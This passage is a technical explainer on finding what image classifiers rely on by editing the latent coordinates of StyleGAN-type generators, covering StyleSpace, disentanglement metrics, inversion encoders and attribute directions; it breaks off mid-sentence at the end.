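# Finding what an image classifier relies on by editing the latent coordinates of a GAN

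## What the method does and why it is used

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each category. It learns from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. One way to find out what that rule depends on is to change one visible property of a picture, keep everything else the same, and run the classifier again.

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives one photograph a probability of 0.90 for "cat". An image generator redraws the photograph with larger pupils but the same fur, ears, pose and background, and the probability falls to 0.80. Pupil size therefore matters to this network, at least for this cat. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper by researchers at Google, uses a case like this to illustrate what an explanation should look like. When the team examined a real cat-or-dog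 classifier, they found that slit-like pupils counted towards "cat", as Lang and Mosseri report in *Introducing StylEx* (2022).

The number that fell is a classifier score, which can be a probability, as here, or a logit, the raw value that the network computes before converting it to a probability. With two classes and a single output, the conversion is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit. The choice matters when an auditor compares edits, because an edit can look negligible in probability if the starting probability was already close to 1. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is a drop of about 0.8 in the logit, but the same logit drop from a starting probability of 0.99 lowers the probability only to about 0.98.

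The redrawn photograph is a counterfactual image, an edited picture that shows what would have changed the classifier's output. Some researchers use the term only for the smallest edit that flips the decision, but an auditor can often learn as much from an edit that shifts the score a lot without changing the decision.

### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

A classifier can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly, but guessed at random when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts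 the label in the training data but is not what the designers meant the classifier to use.

The same authors describe a medical case in which a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, it could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital. The hospital is a confounder because it is related to both the token and the diagnosis, which makes the two correlated even though the token does not cause pneumonia.

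Testing on held-back data does not expose a rule based on a misleading cue, because the held-back pictures usually contain the same cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still treat this as an open practical problem. Many of the repair methods they compared need somebody to mark which pictures contain the cue, so somebody must already have found it.

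Whether pupil shape counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. Slit pupils distinguish cats from dogs, but a cat's pupils widen in dim light, so a network that relies heavily on their shape would presumably do worse on photographs taken at night. The designers need to know that the network responds to pupil shape before they can decide whether this is a problem.

### What a heatmap leaves out

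The usual tool for this job is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the classifier's score. On the cat photograph, a heatmap might highlight the eyes, but it would look the same whether the classifier was responding to their pupil size, iris colour, spacing or glint.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compares two face classifiers, one for "pointy nose" and one for "big nose". Both produce a heatmap centred on the nose, but their rules are nearly opposite, since an edit that lowers the pointy-nose score tends to raise the big-nose score.

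Texture raises the same difficulty. Pneumonia shows on an X-ray mainly as cloudiness in the lungs, and a layperson cannot tell from a highlighted lung that the cloudiness is what matters. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, showed non-experts either counterfactual X-rays or one of two kinds of heatmap. The people who saw counterfactuals understood better how the classifier worked, and reported more satisfaction and trust. The trust result deserves some caution, since people can trust a persuasive image that misrepresents the classifier. Heatmaps can also draw attention away from what the classifier relies on. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and colour and background less often, than participants who did not.

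Heatmaps can still be useful. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters put a white square, five pixels wide, in the top-left corner of every automobile picture in the training set and in none of the cat pictures. On test pictures with the square, the peak of a plain saliency map fell inside it 96% of the time, and the peak of Grad-CAM, another common heatmap method, did so 100% of the time. But the square was always in the same place, and the people checking knew where to look. A colour cast affects the whole picture, so a heatmap can't identify it by highlighting one location.

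### Other pictures that change the score

A photograph of a dog gets a lower cat score than a photograph of a cat, but comparing the two does not show which differences lowered the score. The animals differ in muzzle, ears, fur and posture, and the backgrounds probably differ too. A smooth morph from cat to dog has the same problem, because all the properties change together.

Adversarial examples go wrong in another way. These are pictures that somebody has altered slightly, often by adjusting many pixels by amounts too small to see, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Mathematically they are close relatives of counterfactual images. As Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, sets out, both can come from solving one problem:

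$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda \, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}})$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the edited one, $f$ the classifier and $y_{\text{des}}$ the desired output. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the output towards the target, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, therefore calls an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

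Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples because an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier that is never wrong would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. For example, the nearest picture to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9 would really look like a 9.

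An auditor can't tell from these definitions alone which pictures are informative. If the enlarged pupils had changed the classifier's answer to "dog", the edited picture would be misclassified and close to the original, which would make it an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. It would still be a good explanation, because a person could see and name what changed. Typical adversarial examples are not good explanations because nobody can see and name the change. Minimising pixel distance tends to produce such examples, because the training photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and the classifier is unreliable just outside that part. The method therefore uses the generator to restrict the search to pictures that could pass for photographs.

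### Where the edited pictures come from

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design and compared it to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training plays out this contest:

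$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises the total by giving high probabilities to real images $x$ and low ones to generated images $G(z)$, and the generator lowers it by producing images to which the discriminator gives high probabilities. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Real training is not guaranteed to reach this point. One known failure is that the generator maps many different inputs to the same image and loses variety. This limits an audit, because an auditor can only test properties that the generator can produce.

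A generator makes each image from a vector, and the space of these vectors is called its latent space. Nearby points generally give similar images, so moving along a path between two points changes the image gradually. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two points, the generated handwritten digit changed from a 1 to a 5. To enlarge a cat's pupils, the auditor has to find a step in latent space that changes the pupils and nothing else. The training objective above does not guarantee that such a step exists. Experiments have found that one often does in StyleSpace, an internal space of the later generator StyleGAN2, but the imperfections of these steps carry over to the audits that use them. To edit a real photograph, the auditor also needs an encoder, a network that finds the latent vector from which the generator can rebuild that photograph.

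GANs are no longer the leading image generators, and *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how diffusion models have raised the standard for high-quality images. This kind of audit uses a GAN more for its fixed set of internal numbers, which an auditor can change one at a time, than for its image quality.

### Attributes somebody suspected and attributes nobody did

To test a classifier by enlarging the pupils in an image, a researcher must first think of pupils. Much auditing works this way. A researcher who suspects that a face classifier responds to skin colour, for example, generates faces that differ in skin colour and as little else as possible, then compares the scores. This tests whether an attribute, meaning any visual property that a person can name, affects the scores. A negative result can be useful, but the procedure cannot find attributes that the researcher did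 not think to test.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. To test whether existing tools would help, they trained models on pictures in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background accompanied one class. They counted a model as reliant on the cue only if adding the cue to other pictures made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They compared the explanations of these models with those of normal ones, and ran a blinded study with 200 people, some of whom knew about possible misleading cues.

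Among participants without that warning, none of the three kinds of explanation helped to detect the problem. Among those who had it, there was evidence that one kind, concept activation, helped, but only for visible cues. Concept activation measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, so it also requires the user to name the concept first. The study did not include generated counterfactual images. Its results are a reason to want a method that finds unnamed attributes, but they do not show whether any method does.

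In StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, a program varies the generator's latent coordinates one by one, records how far each moves the classifier's score, and keeps those with the largest effect. A person then looks at the before-and-after pictures and tries to say what changed. The auditor no longer has to guess in advance what the classifier relies on, but now has to interpret the coordinates, because the program doesn't name them. A label such as "pupil size" is a human interpretation.

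### Effects on the classifier and effects in the world

Lang and Mosseri write that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". For example, larger pupils lowered the classifier's cat score, even though the animal was still a cat.

The method supports unusually firm conclusions about the classifier. A trained classifier is a fixed function, so when the auditor runs it on the original and edited pictures, any difference between the scores comes from the difference between the pixels. The description of that difference is more doubtful, because an edit labelled "larger pupils" may also have brightened the eyes or softened the fur. The edit gives no evidence about real cats, since it changes only a picture. The true label is the one a competent judge would assign to the picture, and a sufficiently strange edit may leave the picture without one.

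In medicine, it is easy to mistake a feature that a classifier relies on for a cause of the condition it predicts. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues found in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) that a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gives a higher score when the generator thickens the eyeliner. Eyeliner clearly doesn't lower haemoglobin, but readers might have assumed a causal link if the generator had changed something that sounded more anatomical.

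Correlation in the data is a poor guide to what the classifier uses. For pairs of face attributes, Cohen and colleagues compared how often the labels went together, how often the classifiers' predictions went together, and whether an edit designed to lower one classifier's score also lowered the other's. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both labels and predictions, yet the edits showed little connection between them. The edits showed a strong connection between "pointy nose" and "smiling", although their labels and predictions were only weakly correlated. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier itself introduced this second link. However, the network drawing the edits may change the mouth whenever it changes the nose, which would produce the same numbers.

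How an auditor can use a result depends on whether it concerns the classifier or the medical condition. Edited photographs can show that eyeliner changes the haemoglobin model's score, which a clinic needs to know when deciding whether to use the model. A physician who wants to learn about anaemia from the model needs measurements on patients.

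## The latent spaces of StyleGAN and how well they separate attributes

StyleGAN2, an image generator from NVIDIA, turns random numbers into a picture in several stages. An auditor can edit the numbers at any stage, and the choice matters because a face property that is entangled with several others at one stage may be almost independent of them at the next.

### From noise to image

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the basic design of StyleGAN. Generation begins with a vector $z$ of 512 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. An eight-layer mapping network converts $z$ into a second vector, $w$, also of 512 numbers. The space of $z$ vectors is called Z, and the space of $w$ vectors is called W. Earlier generators fed $z$ into their first layer, whereas StyleGAN starts every image from the same learned block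 of numbers and uses $w$ to adjust each layer that follows.

Each layer works on a stack of feature maps, or channels. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the picture. For layer $l$, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns $w$ into one style value per channel:

$$s^{(l)} = A^{(l)}w + b^{(l)}$$

In the second version of the generator, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, these values scale the weights of the layer's convolution, the operation that combines the incoming feature maps into new ones. If $\theta_{ijk}$ is the weight that connects incoming map $i$ to outgoing map $j$ at filter position $k$, then

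$$\theta'_{ijk} = s_i\,\theta_{ijk}, \qquad \theta''_{ijk} = \frac{\theta'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}\theta'^{\,2}_{ijk}+\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first step is modulation. Doubling $s_i$ doubles the weight that the layer gives to feature map $i$, everywhere in the picture. An edit can still have a local effect, because the map itself may be active only around, say, the mouth. The second step, demodulation, keeps the strength of each outgoing map roughly constant. It also means that raising one style value slightly shrinks the contribution of every other map in the layer, so even an edit to a single number is not perfectly isolated.

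At each resolution, from 4×4 up to 1024×1024 pixels, a layer converts the feature maps to red, green and blue, and the generator adds these colour images together. The colour layers have their own style values. Separate random noise fills in details such as the placement of individual hairs.

StyleSpace, or S, is the collection of all style values. In the 1024-pixel model it has 9,088 coordinates, of which 6,048 scale feature maps and 3,040 belong to the colour layers. Researchers also use W+, in which each of the generator's 18 layers receives its own $w$ vector, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

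A single $w$ normally sets all 9,088 style values, so the style vectors that the generator receives occupy at most a 512-dimensional part of the style space. Changing one style coordinate while holding the rest fixed almost always gives a style vector that no single $w$ could produce. Training doesn't guarantee that the generator will turn such a vector into a realistic image, but in practice it usually does.

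### Why W separates attributes better than Z

Suppose the training photographs include men with short hair and women with hair of every length, but no men with long hair. The normal distribution of $z$ has no gap, so the generator can avoid producing long-haired men only if the mapping from Z to images curves around the missing combination. There may then be no straight line in Z along which only hair length changes. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this curvature.

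Karras and colleagues tested how well latent spaces separate attributes by fitting a flat boundary for each of 40 face attributes and measuring how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the boundary a point was on. Lower scores mean better separation. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z, and StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. When they added a mapping network to the traditional generator, its score in Z rose to 170.29, but it scored 6.52 in its new W space. W can still contain regions that the mapping network never reaches, where the generator may produce poor images. An edit towards a rare combination of attributes can end up in such a region.

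### Scoring disentanglement

Two requirements make a latent space convenient for an auditor: each coordinate should change only one attribute, and each attribute should depend on only one coordinate. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed scores for both in 2018, together with a third score for how well the latent vector predicts the attributes at all. As *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) explains, the calculation starts from a matrix $R$, in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of coordinate $i$ for predicting attribute $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $P_{ij}$, and with $K$ attributes the disentanglement of coordinate $i$ is

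$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

A coordinate that helps predict only one attribute scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The overall disentanglement score is an average of these scores, weighted by each coordinate's importance. Completeness applies the same idea to the columns of $R$, so it is high when only one coordinate helps predict an attribute. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

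Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, computed these scores for a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. They drew 500,000 random $z$ vectors, recorded the matching $w$ and $s$ vectors, and ran 40 attribute classifiers on the resulting faces. The classifiers were trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "grey hair" and "lipstick". They excluded nine attributes that the classifiers judged either present in at most 5% of the images or absent in at most 5%. For each of the remaining 31, they kept only the 2% of faces with the strongest positive classifier scores and the 2% with the strongest negative ones, then used half to train the predictors and half to test them.

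| Latent space | Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Since $z$ determines $w$, and $w$ determines $s$, neither $w$ nor $s$ can hold information about the attributes that $z$ lacks. Z scores 0.72 in the last column because the predictors fail to extract all the information in $z$. *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends the scoring framework, points out that informativeness generally depends on the capacity of the predictor as well as on the latent vector.

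A disentanglement score of 0.75 also reflects less separation than it seems to. With 31 attributes, a coordinate whose importance is split evenly between two of them still scores about 0.80, and one split evenly between three scores about 0.68. The score can also be too low. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) constructs a case in which each coordinate captures one factor well and the others equally poorly. This should count as good separation, but the score is only 0.6. The ranking of the spaces is therefore easier to trust than the individual values.

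Wu and colleagues tested W+ in a separate experiment, building each W+ vector from 18 unrelated $w$ vectors. This gave somewhat unnatural faces and left only 25 usable attributes. W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement, 0.64 for completeness and 0.94 for informativeness, compared with 0.63, 0.81 and 0.98 for S on the same images. S had scored 0.75 for disentanglement on ordinary faces, so the choice of images affects the scores considerably. In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) used the same construction on the successor model StyleGAN3 and judged the W+ scores unreliable because the classifiers misread the unnatural faces. The advantage of S over W+ is therefore less certain than its advantage over W.

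The advantage of S over W reappeared in StyleGAN3. For the version trained on aligned faces, Alaluf and colleagues report disentanglement of 0.89 in S and 0.47 in W. All three StyleSpace authors belonged to that team, so this is not an independent check. *LatentSwap3D* (2022) is closer to an independent check. Simsar, Tonioni and colleagues used the same 40 attributes on three generators that build faces in three dimensions, and in each one an intermediate space separated the attributes better than Z. In π-GAN, disentanglement was 0.44 in Z and 0.80 in the intermediate space. These intermediate spaces are built differently from StyleSpace, so the result supports the broader idea that generators separate attributes better after the random input has passed through a mapping network.

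### Coordinates that act on one part of the picture

An auditor cannot tell from high scores where in the image a coordinate acts. To find out, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 faces and calculated how strongly a small change in each style coordinate would alter each cell of a 32×32 grid over the image. A second network marked which cells showed hair, mouth, clothes and so on. They then measured how much the most affected cells overlapped with each region. They counted a coordinate as local if the same region had the largest overlap in most of the images and the next most frequent region had it at most half as often.

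Of the 6,048 feature-map coordinates in the face model, 1,871 (31%) passed the locality test. More than a third of these acted on clothes and about a fifth on hair. None of the 3,040 colour coordinates passed, since they change colour over large areas and don't change shapes. Models of other subjects had fewer local coordinates, with 913 of 5,952 (15%) for cars and 421 of 5,376 (8%) for bedrooms.

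A local coordinate can still change two things at once, such as the size and colour of the lips. The researchers therefore looked at the ten most local coordinates for each of nine regions and judged by eye which had a meaningful effect. All ten did for the eyebrows and the background, but only four each did for the neck and the ears. Some of the separations are very fine, with different coordinates controlling whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring.

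A search guided by example images found at least one clean control for 16 of 26 face attributes, among them glasses, grey hair and smiling, but none for the other ten, which include "young", "chubby", "big lips" and "high cheekbones". In the FFHQ photographs, big lips correlate with skin colour, and high cheekbones with smiling. Youth has no coordinate of its own, although wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have one. The search was not exhaustive, since the test for local effects had already found clean controls for two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows. Still, an auditor who wants to know how a classifier responds to apparent age will probably need to move several coordinates together.

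### Attribute Dependency

The scores above describe a whole latent space. To compare individual edits, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency, which measures how much an edit to one attribute disturbs the others. They take faces that show little of a target attribute $t$, edit them until the classifier for $t$ has moved by a fixed amount, and record the change in logit, $\Delta l_i$, for every other attribute $i$. The mean version of the measure is

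$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of other attributes and $\sigma(l_i)$ is the usual spread of logits for attribute $i$ across generated faces. A second version, max-AD, keeps only the attribute that the edit disturbs most. Lower values are better in both.

The comparison is fair only if every method changes the target attribute by the same amount. Otherwise, a method could appear to separate attributes well by barely editing the image. The team searched for the edit strength that gave each face the required change, to within 5% of the target attribute's spread, and used the same 3,000 faces for every method. As a control, they changed only the generator's random noise. The resulting images looked almost identical to the originals, but the logits still moved slightly, which shows how much of the measured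 disturbance is classifier noise.

StyleSpace was compared with InterFaceGAN, which uses classifiers to find attribute directions in W, and GANSpace, which finds the main directions of variation and leaves people to name them. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single style coordinates gave lower mean-AD and max-AD than either method at every edit strength tested. They also changed the identity of the face less, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit also added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick edit also lightened the face. All three test attributes come from the 16 with a clean coordinate, so the comparison gives no evidence about the ten without one, where StyleSpace would presumably have done worse.

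### What the attribute classifiers miss

Both kinds of measurement depend on classifiers that have the sort of fault an audit is meant to find. CelebA's lipstick classifier learned mostly from women who wear lipstick, and Wu and colleagues show that it may miss lipstick that is plainly visible on a man. The grey-hair classifier can make the same mistake with women. Wu and colleagues therefore used the change in the logit instead of its sign, and found that it tracked visible changes better. This helps, but an edit that makes a face look more feminine could still change the lipstick logit without changing the lips.

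The opposite error is harder to catch. An edit that alters something unlabelled, such as skin texture or the glint in an eye, counts as clean if the labelled attributes don't change. StyleSpace looks well separated only with respect to the 31 labelled properties. These scores are therefore not enough for an audit that searches for properties nobody suspected. They also don't carry over to a generator of retinal photographs or chest X-rays, because CelebA has no labels for features such as blood vessel width.

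There is less evidence from outside human faces, and most of it is of a different kind. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) applies the StyleSpace search to monkeys and selects five style coordinates for each facial movement, which suggests that the procedure can be used on non-human faces. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) studies a generator of artistic renderings of objects, in which early layers control shape and lighting, middle layers gloss and artistic style, and late layers colour. According to the same paper, it is essential to check first that the generator can reproduce its input accurately, because otherwise an apparent separation of attributes may be only learned noise.

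### Getting a real photograph into the latent space

Everything so far concerns faces that the generator invented. For a real photograph $x$, the auditor has to find the latent vector first, a step known as inversion. One way is to search for the vector directly:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(x, G(w))$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between $x$ and the generator's picture $G(w)$, either pixel by pixel or with a network whose similarity scores resemble human judgements. The search starts over for each photograph and can take thousands of steps. Alternatively, an encoder trained on many photographs can produce a vector in one pass. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) gives the usual comparison, that encoders are faster than optimisation but less precise.

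The auditor must also decide which latent space to search. In their StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues searched only W, where every solution corresponds to an image the generator could have produced on its own. They recovered generated images almost perfectly, but their reconstructions of real photographs differed visibly from the originals. W+ allows a closer match, but it is flexible enough to match even pictures that ought to have no latent vector, so a close match doesn't guarantee that edits will work as intended.

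Wu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they ran the search in three spaces. Reconstructions were most accurate in S, less so in W+ and least accurate in W. Edits to the resulting vectors ranked in the reverse order, with the most natural in W and the least natural in S. Unrestricted search therefore harmed editing most in S, the space with the best-separated coordinates. As a compromise, they used an encoder to find a starting point in S and ran only 50 steps of optimisation from there. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) likewise reports that extra optimisation steps improve the likeness but make the result harder to edit, probably because the vector overfits to the single photograph.

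The most careful study of the trade-off is *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021). It points out that some researchers use "W+" to mean 18 vectors that could each have come from the mapping network, while others use it for any 18 vectors. The paper's encoder, e4e, keeps its vectors close to the mapping network's output in two ways. It predicts one base vector plus offsets for the other layers, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small, and it is trained with a discriminator that pushes each vector to resemble the mapping network's output.

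e4e reconstructed faces less accurately than an otherwise similar encoder without these constraints, with a perceptual error of 0.23 against 0.17. But when 87 people compared edited faces from the two encoders, they chose e4e's as more realistic 86% of the time. The other encoder scored better on FID, a standard automatic measure of image quality, which is a reason not to rely on FID to judge how realistic edited faces look.

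A realistic reconstruction can still omit a feature the classifier relies on. In one of the published examples, the unconstrained encoder keeps a horse's saddle but distorts its head, while e4e produces a convincing horse without the saddle. An audit based on the e4e reconstruction would miss any reliance on the saddle. A simple precaution is to compare the classifier's scores for the original photograph and the unedited reconstruction. StylEx goes further and trains its encoder together with the generator, with the classifier's output as part of the objective.

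### Editing the feature maps themselves

Some of the lost detail can be recovered in F-space, which consists of the feature maps at an intermediate layer of the generator. Because these maps are grids, they can hold details at particular places that a list of style values cannot easily describe. *The Devil is in the Details* (Bobkov, Titov et al., 2024)
uses them to reconstruct photographs more finely and to keep those details through an edit.

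*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) applies the technique to medical images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder first maps each scan to a vector in W+. A second network splits this vector into a common part, for anatomy that both groups share, and a salient part, for features specific to one group. Swapping the salient parts of two scans adds or removes a tumour. The method then measures how the swap changes the feature maps at an intermediate layer, and another network applies that change to feature maps that retain the fine detail of the source scan. The edit is still made in W+, and F-space is used only to render it more faithfully.

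The refinement greatly improved detail, reducing the mean squared error of the reconstruction on healthy brain scans from 0.004 to 0.0002. The exchange worked about as well as before. A classifier assigned 91.4% of the edited scans to the intended group, compared with 93.9% without the refinement. For two types of white blood cell, the figure was 98% with or without it.

He and Gori designed the method to work without a classifier so that a classifier's biases would not shape the edits. Their pictures therefore show how two groups of images differ, and the classifier is used only afterwards, to check the result. The method also exchanges the salient part as a block, so a successful exchange does not show which visible change moved the score. He and Gori add that, without strong assumptions, the data do not determine a unique split into common and salient parts, and that the method cannot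 discover causes. The refinement step is the useful part for an auditor, because it could in principle apply a single-coordinate edit to a photograph while keeping much more of the original detail.

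## Testing an attribute chosen in advance

An auditor who suspects that a face classifier responds to hair length needs to lengthen or shorten the hair in a generated face. The generator has no setting for hair length, so auditors usually compare the latent vectors of long-haired and short-haired faces to find an attribute direction, a line in latent space along which mainly hair length changes.

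### Finding the direction

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced the standard recipe, InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces, ran an attribute classifier on each, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces for every attribute. On 70% of these they trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of points. The points were the latent vectors, so the machine never saw the pictures. In a space of 512 dimensions the boundary is a hyperplane, and the arrow at right angles to it, its normal $n$, is the attribute direction. With $n$ scaled to length 1, the edit is

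$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$

where a positive $\alpha$ adds the attribute and a negative $\alpha$ removes it.

The recipe assumes that the strength of the attribute is $\lambda n^\top z$, where $n^\top z$ is the distance from the boundary and $\lambda$ is a constant, so a step of size $\alpha$ always changes the strength by $\lambda\alpha$. For pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, Shen and colleagues' boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of the clear cases in held-out data, but only 75% to 90% of all generated faces. Borderline faces probably explain much of the gap, since it is unclear, for example, how to label a middle-aged face. The assumption also fails over long distances. Nearly all random latent vectors lie within 5 units of any given boundary, and when Shen and colleagues moved a face much further, it no longer looked like the same person.

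The labels can also come from a photograph dataset or from human raters. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues used the existing labels of CelebA photographs. They trained an encoder to find the photographs' latent vectors, then fitted each boundary to 800 vectors with the attribute and 800 without it. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues paid people to rate 5,000 generated faces. They avoided classifier labels because if a classifier confused two attributes, the direction fitted to its labels would mix them too. For graded attributes such as age and skin colour, they fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and took the direction from the weights.

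### Measuring the response

Denton and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether a face is smiling. If $d$ is an attribute direction, $G$ the generator and $f$ the classifier score between 0 and 1, their score sensitivity is the average change in the score when the edit moves every face by $d$:

$$S(f \circ G, d) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\right]$$

For example, a value of −0.05 for facial hair would mean that adding facial hair lowers the probability of "smiling" by five percentage points on average.

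A second measure, classification sensitivity, uses decisions instead of scores. Let $y$ be 1 if the score reaches a threshold (0.5 in their experiments) and 0 otherwise. Then

$$S(y \circ G, d) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[y(G(z+d)) - y(G(z))\right]$$

This equals the share of faces that flip from "not smiling" to "smiling" minus the share that flip the other way. If 8% flip in each direction, the result is zero even though the edit changed 16% of the decisions, so Denton and colleagues also report the two shares separately. Increases and decreases in the score can also cancel out in the score sensitivity. Averaging absolute differences would prevent this, but they preferred the signed average because they were looking for systematic bias in one direction.

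The result also depends on which faces the auditor starts from. Edits changed the classifier's output more for faces with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 than for faces in general, so an average over all faces can hide a large effect on those the classifier is uncertain about.

A large sensitivity can be appropriate, since a smile classifier should respond to the shape of the mouth. It should not respond to hair colour, but a hair-colour edit may still produce a large sensitivity if it also changes the mouth. Denton and colleagues inspected the edited faces and judged that expressions stayed the same. They also saw that the heavy-makeup edit often changed the hair, so a response to that edit might be a response to hair. They proposed measuring such side effects by asking people what had changed, but left that study for later.

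### Choosing style coordinates from a few examples

In StyleSpace, one coordinate often controls an attribute, so researchers can look for that coordinate instead of fitting a boundary. Wu and colleagues find it using only examples that have the attribute. This helps with an attribute like blond hair, where a fair set of negative examples would have to include every other hair colour.

They first express each example's style values relative to the whole population of generated faces. For coordinate $u$, with population mean $\mu^p_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma^p_u$, the normalised difference of an example with style value $s_u$ is

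$$\delta_u = \frac{s_u - \mu^p_u}{\sigma^p_u}$$

They then take the mean $\mu^e_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma^e_u$ of these differences over the examples, and rank the coordinates by

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

If grey-haired faces average two standard deviations above the population mean on some coordinate, with a spread of 0.5 among themselves, the ratio is 4. A coordinate with the same average but a spread of 2 gets a ratio of 1, because many of the grey-haired faces are close to the population average on it.

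With 1,000 examples per attribute, the top-ranked coordinate was a working control for 14 of the 16 attributes that had one. Wu and colleagues then tried sets of 10, 20 and 30 examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair, and counted a success when the top five coordinates included a control they had already verified. With 20 examples and the search restricted to coordinates that act on the relevant part of the face, the success rate was above 92%, though someone still has to look at the top few coordinates and pick the one that works.

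If most of the grey-haired examples are wrinkled men, coordinates for wrinkles and masculinity will also rank highly. The earring control that Wu and colleagues found was entangled with gender, probably for a similar reason.

### Why directions tilt

When Balakrishnan and colleagues moved faces along their first direction for hair length, the faces with shorter hair also looked more masculine. Short hair is more common on men than on women in the generator's training photographs, and the faces it generates follow the same pattern.

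In the linear model, two attributes with strengths $\lambda_1 n_1^\top z$ and $\lambda_2 n_2^\top z$ can be correlated only if their directions overlap, because the numbers in $z$ are independent of one another. Their correlation is exactly $n_1^\top n_2$, the cosine of the angle between the directions. Shen and colleagues measured both quantities. For gender and glasses, the cosine was 0.52 and the correlation across generated faces was 0.47; for age and gender, they were 0.49 and 0.42. The directions for pose and smile were almost at right angles to all the others. Shen and colleagues attribute the overlaps to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

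The remedy is to remove the overlap by orthogonalisation, which replaces $n_1$ with

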